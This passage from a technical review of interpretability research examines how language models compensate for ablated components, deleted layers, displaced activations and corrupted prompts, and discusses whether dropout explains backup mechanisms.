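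The researchers fitted the line at doses of 1, 0 and −1. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of the 81 directions, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays probably doesn't carry over to other models, since the researchers picked the directions by vocabulary.

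They then tested the fitted lines at doses of ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (R²) in these new measurements, depending on the model. The typical error was about 9% of a direction's full range of response. The lines would have fit much worse if most directions' responses had stayed at one level and then jumped to another.

The result is still weaker evidence for an exact law than the R² suggests. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the squared error of a single straight line, so the true responses curve slightly. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that a line fits better than every other smooth curve. The fit also allows separate values of "own" for true and false statements. In Mistral, a simpler version with one shared value predicted worse than always guessing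 the average. If the researchers added the second value after seeing that failure, the test was no longer fully blind.

A bigger concern is that each measurement is a mean over hundreds of statement pairs, which can hide abrupt switches in individual pairs. If a direction switched on abruptly for every pair, but at doses spread evenly across the range (0.8 for one pair, 0.3 for another, −0.6 for a third), the average would still fall on a straight line. Plotting the responses of individual pairs would be a good way to check this.

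Ahmad and colleagues also say that their results don't rule out real switches elsewhere, meaning parts that barely respond in the clean model and become active only under ablation.

The responses are also linear only over a limited range. At doses of −3, −5 and −7, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines beyond a full swap. These doses set the core to values that no statement in the experiment produced, so the responses to them may matter little for ordinary runs. The main experiment also covers only one task and measures the verdict at a single token position.

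### What the weights predict

If the slopes came from the experimental procedure, the weights should not predict them. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream, and scored this alignment against 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Directions with stronger alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

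This supports the idea that the coupling is part of the trained network. But alignment doesn't predict whether a direction will be a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the size of a direction's contribution in the clean run about as strongly as with the slope.

Normalization explains very little of the response. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution in the directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one in each of three models. The share reached 4.5% at a dose of −7 and was 0.6% at a full swap. Rescaling the stream also multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why contributions switch from opposing to supporting in many of these directions.

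This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger estimate for single heads, because deleting a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping one value for another doesn't necessarily do so.

### The same slope can mean cancellation or backup

For Ahmad and colleagues, a negative slope means that a direction was already opposing the core, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. The slope alone can't establish that, because the cancelling part and the backup in the toy networks both have a slope of −0.7 and would both count as counterweights. Only the value of "own" differs: it is 0 for the part that cancels and 0.7 for the backup. The published fits include real neurons of both kinds. The last three columns here follow from the fitted lines, averaged over true and false statements:

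| Neuron | own | γ | Contribution at λ = 1 | At λ = 0 | At λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27 | −1.79 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma, layer 38 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
| Llama, layer 23 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Mistral, layer 24 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |

The Mistral neuron behaves almost exactly like a toy backup. It contributes almost nothing in the clean run, and its contribution to the right verdict grows as the core's signal weakens. The Qwen neuron pushes against the right verdict at every dose in the range, though less strongly as the core weakens.

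Cancellation seems to be the more common pattern. At the neutral dose, 33 of the 52 counterweights still oppose the right verdict or contribute almost nothing, and this group has most of the steepest slopes. The other 19 support the right verdict, though usually by a small amount.

Counterweights also vary a lot in how much they help. With the core fully swapped, Gemma's margin on true statements was 1.55, and overwriting the layer 38 neuron lowered it to 1.08. The neuron made up for about 17% of the loss on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, overwriting the layer 23 neuron only lowered the margin from 1.44 to 1.42. In Qwen, overwriting the layer 27 neuron raised the margin from 1.12 to 1.50, because the neuron was still pushing the output away from the right answer.

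### Turning down the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the dose experiment on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. The core was heads 9.6 and 9.9, two of the three name movers. Each pair of prompts used the same sentence with the two names swapped. Of the ten heads in the circuit that come late enough to respond, seven had reliable, nearly linear responses, all with negative slopes.

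Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.13. The third name mover, 10.0, was also among the seven, so it partly compensates for the other two.

The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It reads the name movers largely through 10.7, whose output was also changing. When the researchers fixed 10.7 at its swapped value along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

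The last two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had no reliable slope, although Wang and colleagues list both as backups. The result for 10.6 is surprising because Gong and colleagues use that head as their example of a dormant backup. They found that its direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers.

The two experiments differ in several ways, including which name movers they disturbed and whether they measured direct or total effects. All ten heads had reliable slopes under the method that Ahmad and colleagues used to choose replacement values in the true-or-false task. The count of seven therefore depends partly on the procedure.

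Gong and colleagues also turned the name movers down gradually, by multiplying the output of all three by a number between 1 and 0. At each strength, they measured how much of the logit difference was lost when they ablated a backup head as well, and did the same for random heads:

| Name movers' strength | Logit difference | Loss from ablating a backup | Loss from ablating a random head |
|---|---|---|---|
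| 100% | 2.583 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 75% | 2.502 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 25% | 2.398 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 0% | 2.357 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

Each step adds 0.014 or 0.015 to the backups' effect, with no sign of a threshold. The backups also have some effect when the name movers are at full strength, so "dormant" is a little too strong for the average backup. If the same linear trend continued past full strength, the backups' effect would reach zero only when the name movers' output was about 1.8 times normal.

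These figures are averages over heads and prompts, so they could hide switches, as the true-or-false results could. Their scale also differs slightly from that of the doses, because scaling a head towards zero removes the output it writes on every prompt as well as its information about the name.

A dormant backup can still respond proportionally. In the mathematical example that Gong and colleagues use to define a perfectly dormant backup, the backup contributes an amount proportional to 1 − q, where q is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 with them removed. If q could take values in between, the contribution would rise in a straight line from zero as q fell from 1, as in the toy backup.

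### Layers that correct the layer before

A similar response occurs between whole layers in ordinary runs. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers write partly opposing vectors in five of seven model families. This opposition alone does not show that either layer responds to the other, because an earlier part of the stream might drive both. To test for a direct dependence, they scaled one layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B from zero to twice its normal strength and measured the direction of what the next layer wrote.

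The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing that output could turn the opposition into support, so that the next layer wrote a vector pointing partly in the *same* direction as the missing one. This reversal was strongest in the model's earlier layers. At well above double the normal strength, the opposition started to weaken, much as the counterweights' responses level off at extreme doses.

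Patrawala and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which measures an angle rather than an amount. For modest similarities like these, mostly between −0.4 and 0, the similarity is nearly proportional to the amount as long as the rest of the next layer's output keeps roughly the same length. They also warn that removing a layer's output creates a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the support that appears after removal may have a different cause from the ordinary opposition.

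MLP layers make most of the corrections. They tend to oppose both the attention layer just before them and the previous MLP layer, whereas attention layers tend to agree with one another. The amount of correction depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of adjacent layers clearly opposed each other at a line break, compared with 7.6 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on the surrounding text, had some of the highest counts.

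### Which directions a layer cancels

A layer could oppose the previous one by shrinking everything the previous layer wrote, or by removing some parts and keeping others. To find out which, Patrawala and colleagues used the layer's Jacobian, J. If the layer's input changes by a small amount Δ, its output changes by approximately JΔ. The residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

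What matters here is how much of the response lies along the original change. That depends only on the symmetric part of the matrix, (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. This symmetric matrix has 4,096 perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. If a small change of size 1 enters along a direction with eigenvalue μ, the layer adds μ along that direction and leaves 1 + μ in the stream:

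| Eigenvalue | Layer's response along the direction | Left in the stream |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 (fully cancelled) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 (untouched) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (reinforced) |

The layer may also write something at right angles to the change, which the eigenvalue doesn't capture.

About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so the layer counteracts changes in most directions at least slightly. Patrawala and colleagues then looked at the fifty directions that carried the most of the previous layer's output. The eigenvalues for these directions clustered around −1 and 0.5 in pairs of layers that opposed each other, and around zero in other pairs. In opposing pairs, the next layer therefore seems to cancel parts of the previous layer's output almost completely and reinforce others.

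Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as one layer writing several candidate features and the next layer removing the wrong ones. For instance, at the "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. They didn't test this directly.

The fifty directions account for only about 15% of the variance in the previous layer's output, so the rest of that output could behave differently. The Jacobian is also accurate only for small changes. Its error was around 5% when the previous layer's output changed by up to a tenth, but that doesn't show it can predict what happens when the output is removed entirely.

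### A fixed response can still regulate

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the "passive release of a pre-existing coupling" and not a reactive process. Their evidence suggests that many responses are already present in the clean model, but that doesn't mean those responses regulate nothing. None of the three papers examines this inference, so what follows is analysis rather than an experimental finding.

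A simple thermostatic radiator valve opens further as a room gets colder. Suppose it supplies 4 units of heat for every degree below 25°C:

heat = 4 × (25 − room temperature) = 100 − 4 × room temperature

The valve's output is a fixed intercept plus a fixed negative slope times the room temperature, the same form as the law for counterweights. The room loses 1 unit of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 22°C, where the valve supplies 12 units and the room loses 12. If the temperature outside falls to 0°C, the room settles at 20°C, where the valve supplies 20 units and the room loses 20. If the valve had still supplied only 12 units, the room would have fallen to 12°C.

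The valve was already partly open before the weather changed, and its coefficient stays the same throughout, so nothing in it switches on. It is a proportional controller, one of the simplest regulators, and it corrects most of a disturbance but not all of it, which leaves the room 2 degrees colder than before. We would therefore expect a standing, linear and incomplete response from some regulators, as well as from a part that merely cancels.

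Whether a response restores the right answer depends on its intercept. If the toy parts had slopes of −1 instead of −0.7, the cancellation network would output P − P = 0 and the backup network would output P + (1 − P) = 1. Both outputs would stay constant as P changed, but only the backup network would keep the right answer. The counterweights that still oppose the right verdict at the neutral dose are closer to the cancellation network. They make the verdict less sensitive to the core without restoring its original value.

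The cancelled directions in Patrawala and colleagues' experiment raise a similar problem. When the eigenvalue is −1, small changes along such a direction before the next layer don't affect the stream after it. A program that overwrites its output register has the same property, so the property alone doesn't show that the model is returning to a target.

What a part responds to also matters. The valve senses the temperature of the room, so it corrects for an open window as well as for cold weather. A heating system that relied only on an outdoor thermometer could use the same straight-line rule, but it would not correct for the open window. No component in a forward pass can sense the result of its own output, as the valve does, but a later layer can read a running total that includes the outputs of many earlier layers.

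Some parts in these experiments respond to more than one source. Ahmad and colleagues also disturbed the models with a learned perturbation unrelated to the swap. Of the 31 directions they tested with both disturbances, 15 came to support the right verdict on both true and false statements under the swap, the perturbation and the two combined. Head 10.7 suppresses whichever earlier word the model is predicting, regardless of which heads produced the prediction. This makes it more like the room thermostat, although it limits the model's confidence rather than temperature.

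The backup name movers are the parts that actually help restore "Mary". They look more like the outdoor thermometer, because McDougall and colleagues found that most of them hardly react to the "Mary" direction itself.

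## Deleting layers and displacing activations

A good regulator copes with more than one kind of disturbance, so one way to look for regulation in a language model is to disturb it in ways other than disabling a chosen part. Researchers have deleted whole layers, changed their order, displaced activations in the residual stream and corrupted the prompt. Models often tolerate these disturbances, but a model can tolerate a disturbance without correcting it.

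### Residual networks as many paths

The finding that a deep network can lose layers almost harmlessly is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to a running sum, as transformer layers do. For an input x and three blocks, the sum is

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)) + f₃(x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)))

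A residual network can be described as a collection of paths. A signal can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them.

Deleting any single layer of VGG, an older design in which each layer reads only the output of the layer before, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block of a 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. Deleting ten blocks left about one path in a thousand, but the error rate was still only around 20%. Shuffling more blocks also increased errors smoothly.

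A small example shows why losing half the paths can change the output so little. Suppose the input is 1 and each of three successive blocks adds a tenth of its input to that input. The path that skips all three blocks contributes 1, the three paths through a single block contribute 0.1 each, the three through two blocks contribute 0.01 each, and the one through all three contributes 0.001, for an output of 1.331. Deleting the middle block removes four of the eight paths, but the output falls only 9%, to 1.21.

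This network has no repair mechanism. The middle block contributed 0.11 directly, but deleting it causes a drop of 0.121 because the last block then receives slightly less input. Self-repair is therefore −0.121 − (−0.11) = −0.011. The network is robust even though its self-repair score is slightly negative.

Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are combined, because its performance declined gradually as they deleted blocks, as an ensemble's does when models are removed. The comparison is only about behaviour, since real blocks are nonlinear and their output isn't literally a sum over separate paths. The researchers hadn't trained the network to cope with missing blocks. They found that most of the training signal in a 110-layer network came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep, which may help explain why so few blocks were essential.

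### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) did similar experiments on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and ran the models on text from the Pile. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original top-ranked predictions.

That range can't include the first layer. Deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model, spreading the predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. The middle layers were much more tolerant, and swapping them did less damage than deleting them. Lad and colleagues suggest that the tolerance of layers past the midpoint reflects redundancy or a capacity for self-repair, but counting unchanged predictions can't distinguish the two.

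A better test is to look at what the remaining layers do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80, while it processed ten school mathematics problems. For each later layer, they calculated

relative change = length of (clean output − output after the skip) / length of clean output

and took the largest value at any token position in any problem, so that a rare response would still show up.

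Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but still affected the prediction. The late layers therefore seem to make largely independent adjustments. If a model has forty such layers, removing one can leave most of its answer intact simply because the other thirty-nine work as before.

This is probably the clearest evidence of robustness without repair, but it doesn't rule out repair. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a layer that changes its output only along the direction of the right answer could restore much of that answer's logit with only a small relative change.

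Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers at early token positions only and measured the effect at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. This is relevant to the concern that a model showing the Hydra effect might recover the next token but lose information it needs for later words. In Llama 3.1 70B, at least, that information comes mostly from the first half of the layers.

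### Layers that commute but can't replace each other

A model can tolerate having two layers swapped even if the layers aren't redundant. Adding 3 and 5 to a number raises it by 8 in either order, but neither step can replace the other, because adding 3 twice raises it by 6 and adding 5 twice raises it by 10.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tests the two properties separately, by exchanging the weights of two layers or by copying one layer's weights over the other's. It measures damage as the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which is zero if they don't change. In every case tested, exchanging two layers did no more damage than copying.

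In GPT-2 Medium, most neighbouring layers could replace each other. Copying gave a divergence below 0.1, Garcia's threshold for layers that do meaningfully different things, for all but the first of the 23 neighbouring pairs, which reached 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, the average for neighbouring pairs was about 1.13, even after Garcia left out three pairs without a finite value, so most neighbouring layers aren't copies of one another. Llama-3.1-8B had smaller values, so newer models don't all follow one pattern.

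The effect also depends on the layer's position. In the 36-layer model that *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examines, skipping or repeating a block that spanned layer 6 destroyed accuracy. Skipping layers past layer 25 left accuracy roughly unchanged, and repeating layers 18 to 22 improved it slightly.

*From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that swapping pairs of layers damaged a fully looped model, which runs the same layers repeatedly, much more than an ordinary one. This shows that repetition alone doesn't make a network tolerant, even though the square-root program recovers by repeating one step. The two tests differ, though, since one reorders layers and the other overwrites an estimate.

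### Tasks that don't survive a missing layer

Much ordinary text is easy to predict, so a model can keep most of its predictions and still lose an ability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. The models mostly kept their ability to summarize, but removing certain layers sharply lowered their scores on mathematics and coding. These layers differed between models and tasks.

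This may be partly because small errors accumulate over a long answer. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 50-token answer would stay intact only about 8% of the time. But Shrestha and colleagues also asked for the first token of the answer to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy even on these, so the model had lost some of its ability to do arithmetic.

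Removing several layers from Llama cut its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining the smaller model on problems of the same kind raised its accuracy only to 51.5%.

The choice of target matters here as well. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) looks at questions that models could answer with or without a list of options. After pruning, models often failed to produce the answer on their own but still picked it from the list. Someone who looked only at multiple-choice scores would conclude that the answer had survived.

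### Activation plateaus

A less drastic disturbance than deleting layers is to displace the residual stream at one position. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model, Qwen2-0.5B, continues the first with "quiet" and the second with "a".

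They recorded the activation, meaning the vector in the residual stream, at the last position after the first layer of each run. Then they ran the first prompt again with a blend of the two activations in that place:

blend = A + t(B − A)

Here A and B are the activations from the first and second prompts, and t runs from 0 to 1. At each t, they measured how far the final residual stream was from the first prompt's.

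This distance stayed almost flat at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and was almost flat again until the end. It would have grown in a straight line if the output had changed in proportion to the blend. The flat region around a natural activation is called an activation plateau. Prompts with closely related endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave a nearly straight line, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both activations lie in the same region. They saw similar plateaus in most of the model families they tried, with Gemma as the notable exception.

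Blending explores only the line between two prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, instead rotate an activation towards any direction they choose, keeping its length constant so that a change of length doesn't add an effect of its own. If a is the activation, ‖a‖ its length, and u a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, then a rotation by the angle θ gives

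new activation = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Rotating an activation of length 10 by 30° leaves a component of 8.66 along the original direction and adds a component of 5 perpendicular to it. The length is still √(8.66² + 5²) = 10.

They usually rotate the activation after an early layer and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves from its value in the undisturbed run. They count the plateau as ending at the smallest angle where this distance exceeds a set threshold. They found plateaus in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma may have looked like an exception earlier because of the version or the method used.

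### Why superposition would require error correction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether plateaus come from error correction. They drew on a theory about superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features interfere.

Suppose two features have directions with cosine similarity 0.1. When one is active at strength 1, a component that reads the other picks up 0.1. A single error of this size is harmless, but a hundred of them with random signs typically add up to about √100 × 0.1 = 1, which is as large as a real signal. A network that computes with such features over many layers has to remove the noise before it builds up.

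One way to do this is to treat weak readings as zero and pass strong ones on. The network would then ignore a displacement spread thinly over many features, but respond to a displacement of the same size along one feature.

The exponent p measures this preference. Take two directions, and let x and y be how far the activation has moved along each when the plateau breaks, as fractions of the distance that would break it along that direction alone. The researchers fit

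xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, this gives:

| p | Movement along each direction, as a share of its own breaking distance | Total displacement, compared with a single direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.12 |
| Infinite | 100% | 1.41 |

When p is 2, a mixture of the two directions breaks the plateau as easily as a single direction, so neither direction is special. When p is larger, the mixture has to go further. At the extreme, each direction has its own threshold, and moving along one doesn't help cross the other's.

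A value of 2 isn't enough for error correction in superposition, because the model's sensitivity would then depend on a single matrix. That matrix has at most as many special directions as the residual stream has dimensions, and superposition involves more features than that.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions with a clear meaning, which the researchers found by averaging the difference between activations on matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The median was 2.19 for features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. It was 2.02 for both random directions and the strictest control, which averaged differences between randomly paired prompts and so lacked only the shared meaning.

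The result for meaningful directions held in all six models. It also held across different layers, thresholds and measures, with averages between 2.24 and 2.63.

This effect is consistent but small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single direction. The true effect may be larger, because the directions are only estimates of the features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones.

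The plateaus are weaker evidence than p. A model that gives correct answers to many slightly different inputs has to ignore small variations, whether or not it uses superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could reflect this general robustness. They also mention preliminary work in which some directions with a high p didn't behave like features, so a high p doesn't prove that a direction is a feature.

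### Separate basins for natural activations

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) mapped the space around activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They drew a circle through an activation, centred on zero so that every point on it had the same length, and passed the points through one or more layers. They then measured how much each point's length grew and how far apart neighbouring points ended up.

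Synthetic activations that statistically resemble natural ones served as a comparison. The kind that was harder to distinguish from natural activations consisted of random vectors with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates.

Natural activations grew modestly in length at most layers, while synthetic ones often shrank. A circle through two natural activations also had a barrier between them, where the layers pushed neighbouring points far apart. Synthetic pairs generally had no such barrier. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that natural activations occupy separate, closely packed basins, while synthetic ones tend to share a basin.

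The table gives the AUROC for each test on the harder synthetic activations. This is the chance that the test ranks a natural example above a synthetic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Model | Growth in length, best layer | Growth in length, last layer tested | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.742 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

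The growth test looks better than it is because its result is the best from more than a dozen layers, and it was close to chance at the end of two of the models. The barrier test is more convincing because the researchers validated it on a new set of pairs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), an earlier study, also found that synthetic activations lacked the plateaus of real ones.

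Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic activations partway through a model. Over the following layers, the growth of these activations gradually approached that of natural ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction that moves an unnatural activation towards a natural region. The fixed layers shape where activations go, and the researchers call these dynamics passive, comparing them to a pair of jointed legs that can walk down a slope without muscles.

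Finlayson and colleagues use "basin" more loosely than Flint's definition does. They identify a basin by how little the layers spread nearby points apart compared with points further away. Points in a basin don't have to converge on a single state.

### Its own clean state or any natural state

A displaced activation could return to the state it would have had without the disturbance, or it could move to some other state that ordinary text could produce. The difference is crucial when the model is meant to answer a particular prompt.

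After a small displacement, the activation seems to end up near its own clean state. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure distance from the undisturbed run of the same prompt, so a plateau in their experiment means the late residual stream is close to where it would have been without the displacement. The blends in Janiak and colleagues' experiment behave the same way up to the jump, after which the output approaches that of the other prompt. If "baseball" and "football" lie in separate regions, a small push would leave the Wagner answer intact, but a larger one could make the model answer "football" confidently.

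The drift of synthetic activations can't show whether self-repair restores a target or relies on redundant circuitry. A synthetic activation doesn't come from any prompt, so it has no clean state to return to. An activation could also grow in length at a natural rate while carrying the wrong information. Finlayson and colleagues didn't test whether a displaced natural activation returns to its own clean state.

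A run can even end close to the clean state without later layers correcting the displacement. Suppose that a displacement has length 5 when the stream has length 10, and that later layers don't respond to it as they increase the stream's length to 200. The displacement still has length 5, but that is now 2.5% of the stream's length instead of 50%, so the final normalization makes its effect on the logits correspondingly small.

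Active correction would require later layers to write something that cancels the displacement, as Patrawala and colleagues found they do along some directions. A direct test would measure how much of the original displacement remains at each layer, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the residual stream.

Redundancy could also contribute, because if the experimenter moves the activation at only one position, later attention layers can still read undisturbed information from the other positions. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Finlayson and colleagues found similar basins after removing all the context except a marker for the start of the text. They attribute most of the effect to the MLP layers.

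### Damaged prompts

Damaging the prompt corrupts a model's input before the first layer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers only on clean number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8, 10". They then zeroed or replaced some of the numbers and had the models predict the next one. With 40% of the numbers damaged, their ten-layer model still gave the right answer about half the time.

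The prompt in this task is highly redundant. The sequence rises by a constant step, so any two intact neighbours are enough to find the step. With 40% of the numbers damaged at random, about 36% of neighbouring pairs are still intact. The model must avoid being misled by the wrong numbers, which is an achievement, but it doesn't have to reconstruct them.

To find out where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran the damaged prompt and replaced activations at chosen positions with those from the clean run. At the first layer, restoring a damaged position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had the larger effect. In the late layers, almost all the effect came from restoring the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

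They describe this as a two-phase process of repair, but the pattern shows where the two runs differ, and it would probably look much the same if the model were spreading the damage instead of repairing it. Any transformer has to carry information from earlier positions to the last one, and Meng and colleagues saw a similar shift from the subject's name to the end of the prompt when they traced factual recall.

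Comparing successful and failed runs is more informative. In successful runs of the ten-layer model, the activation at the last position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the clean activation at every layer. In failed runs, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the end. Successful runs therefore stayed close to their own clean state rather than some other natural state. But if the activation had been disturbed and then returned, its similarity should have fallen and then recovered. It stayed high throughout, which suggests that the damage never moved the activation far at that position.

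The pattern was less clear in the five pretrained models, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, successful and failed runs both stayed close to the clean direction, so closeness alone didn't predict whether a run would succeed.

Garg and Beck also examined the curvature of the path from the clean activation to the damaged one. If e is the difference between the two, they moved a fraction t of the way along it and compared the actual change in the logit with a straight-line prediction from the slope at the clean activation:

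error = | actual change − t × (slope · e) |

At the final layer, the error over the full distance was six to eight times as large in failed runs as in successful ones. At a quarter of that distance, the difference was small.

They argue that failed runs enter more curved regions and aren't simply further from the clean state, because the ratio between the two groups' errors grew with t. But this ratio can also grow when both groups follow the same curve. Suppose the error is x² + x⁴ for both groups, where x is the distance from the clean activation, and failed runs end at a distance of 1.4 while successful ones end at 1. The ratio then rises from about 2.1 a quarter of the way along to 2.9 at the end. A fairer comparison would match failed and successful runs by the size of their displacement.

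On average across layers, removing all eight heads in a single layer barely changed the ten-layer model's accuracy on damaged sequences. Because the model has no MLPs, this amounts to deleting the layer. No single layer therefore seems responsible for recovery, although the average could hide one that matters much more than the others.

Garg and Beck treat recovery from damaged input as related to, but distinct from, self-repair after ablation. A damaged prompt affects every layer from the start, whereas ablation removes something an intact model has already computed.

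### Recovery during generation

The experiments on displaced activations study a single forward pass, but a model writing a long answer also takes its own earlier words as input. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics at every token. In 3.8% of its responses, the model explicitly started again, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer; four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. The moment of correction depended largely on the text already written, since the same model also corrected itself when it continued an off-topic opening without any steering. This is a feedback loop like that of the radiator valve, because the model's output becomes part of its next input, which doesn't happen within a single forward pass.

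## When compensation appears in training, and proposed reasons for it

McGrath and colleagues point out that the Hydra effect seems to use parameters to protect against damage that never happens in ordinary use. Either similar damage happens during training, or the compensating parts serve another purpose in ordinary runs.

### Dropout

Dropout is the obvious candidate for damage during training. It sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero on each training pass, which discourages parts of the network from relying too heavily on one another. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes how its use has declined, from half of the values in the original 2012 version to a tenth in GPT-2 and no reported use in recent open models such as LLaMA.

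Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout produced GPT-2 small's backup name movers, which was a reasonable guess. If dropout acts on attention weights, as it commonly does, a name mover that attends almost entirely to "Mary" loses most of its output on about one training pass in ten. This is close to ablating the head, so a second head that could supply the name would lower the training loss.

Dropout can't be necessary for compensation, because McGrath and colleagues found compensation in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout hypothesis, but that is slightly too strong, because dropout may still have increased the amount of compensation in GPT-2.

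An informal comparison with GPT-Neo, a model the size of GPT-2 small, is tentative evidence for this. In *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, Arora recalled that GPT-Neo's developers hadn't used dropout, and thought dropout was responsible for backup heads. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of *Copy Suppression*, replied that compensation still seemed to occur in GPT-Neo, but less.

Conmy gave the model ten random tokens followed by the same ten. Ablating three of the induction heads in layer 6 lowered the model's error. After he ablated a fourth head in that layer, ablating the same three raised the error. Because all four are in the same layer, ablating the fourth can't have changed the output of the other three, so later layers must have used that output differently. The result is worth following up, but it comes from one model and one kind of prompt, so it can't show how much dropout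 matters.

Adjacent-layer correction, in which a layer cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, fits the dropout explanation even less well. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in two model families, GPT-2 and Phi, which both include dropout after the attention and MLP layers. They suggest that this design difference may explain why the correction is missing. Perhaps a layer can't safely cancel something that dropout may already have removed. With only two families lacking the correction, this is only a correlation. GPT-2 small has backup heads but no adjacent-layer correction, so the two behaviors probably don't share a single cause.

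Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and two sizes of Pythia with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better. The BERT models trained without dropout were also slightly easier to edit, meaning it was easier to change their answers to factual questions. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that dropout causes a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them.

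Dropout would then lead directly to redundancy, but there is little evidence for this. The editing method that showed a difference succeeded more than 99% of the time either way, and a second method showed no significant difference. The experiment also did not count copies of facts or measure self-repair.

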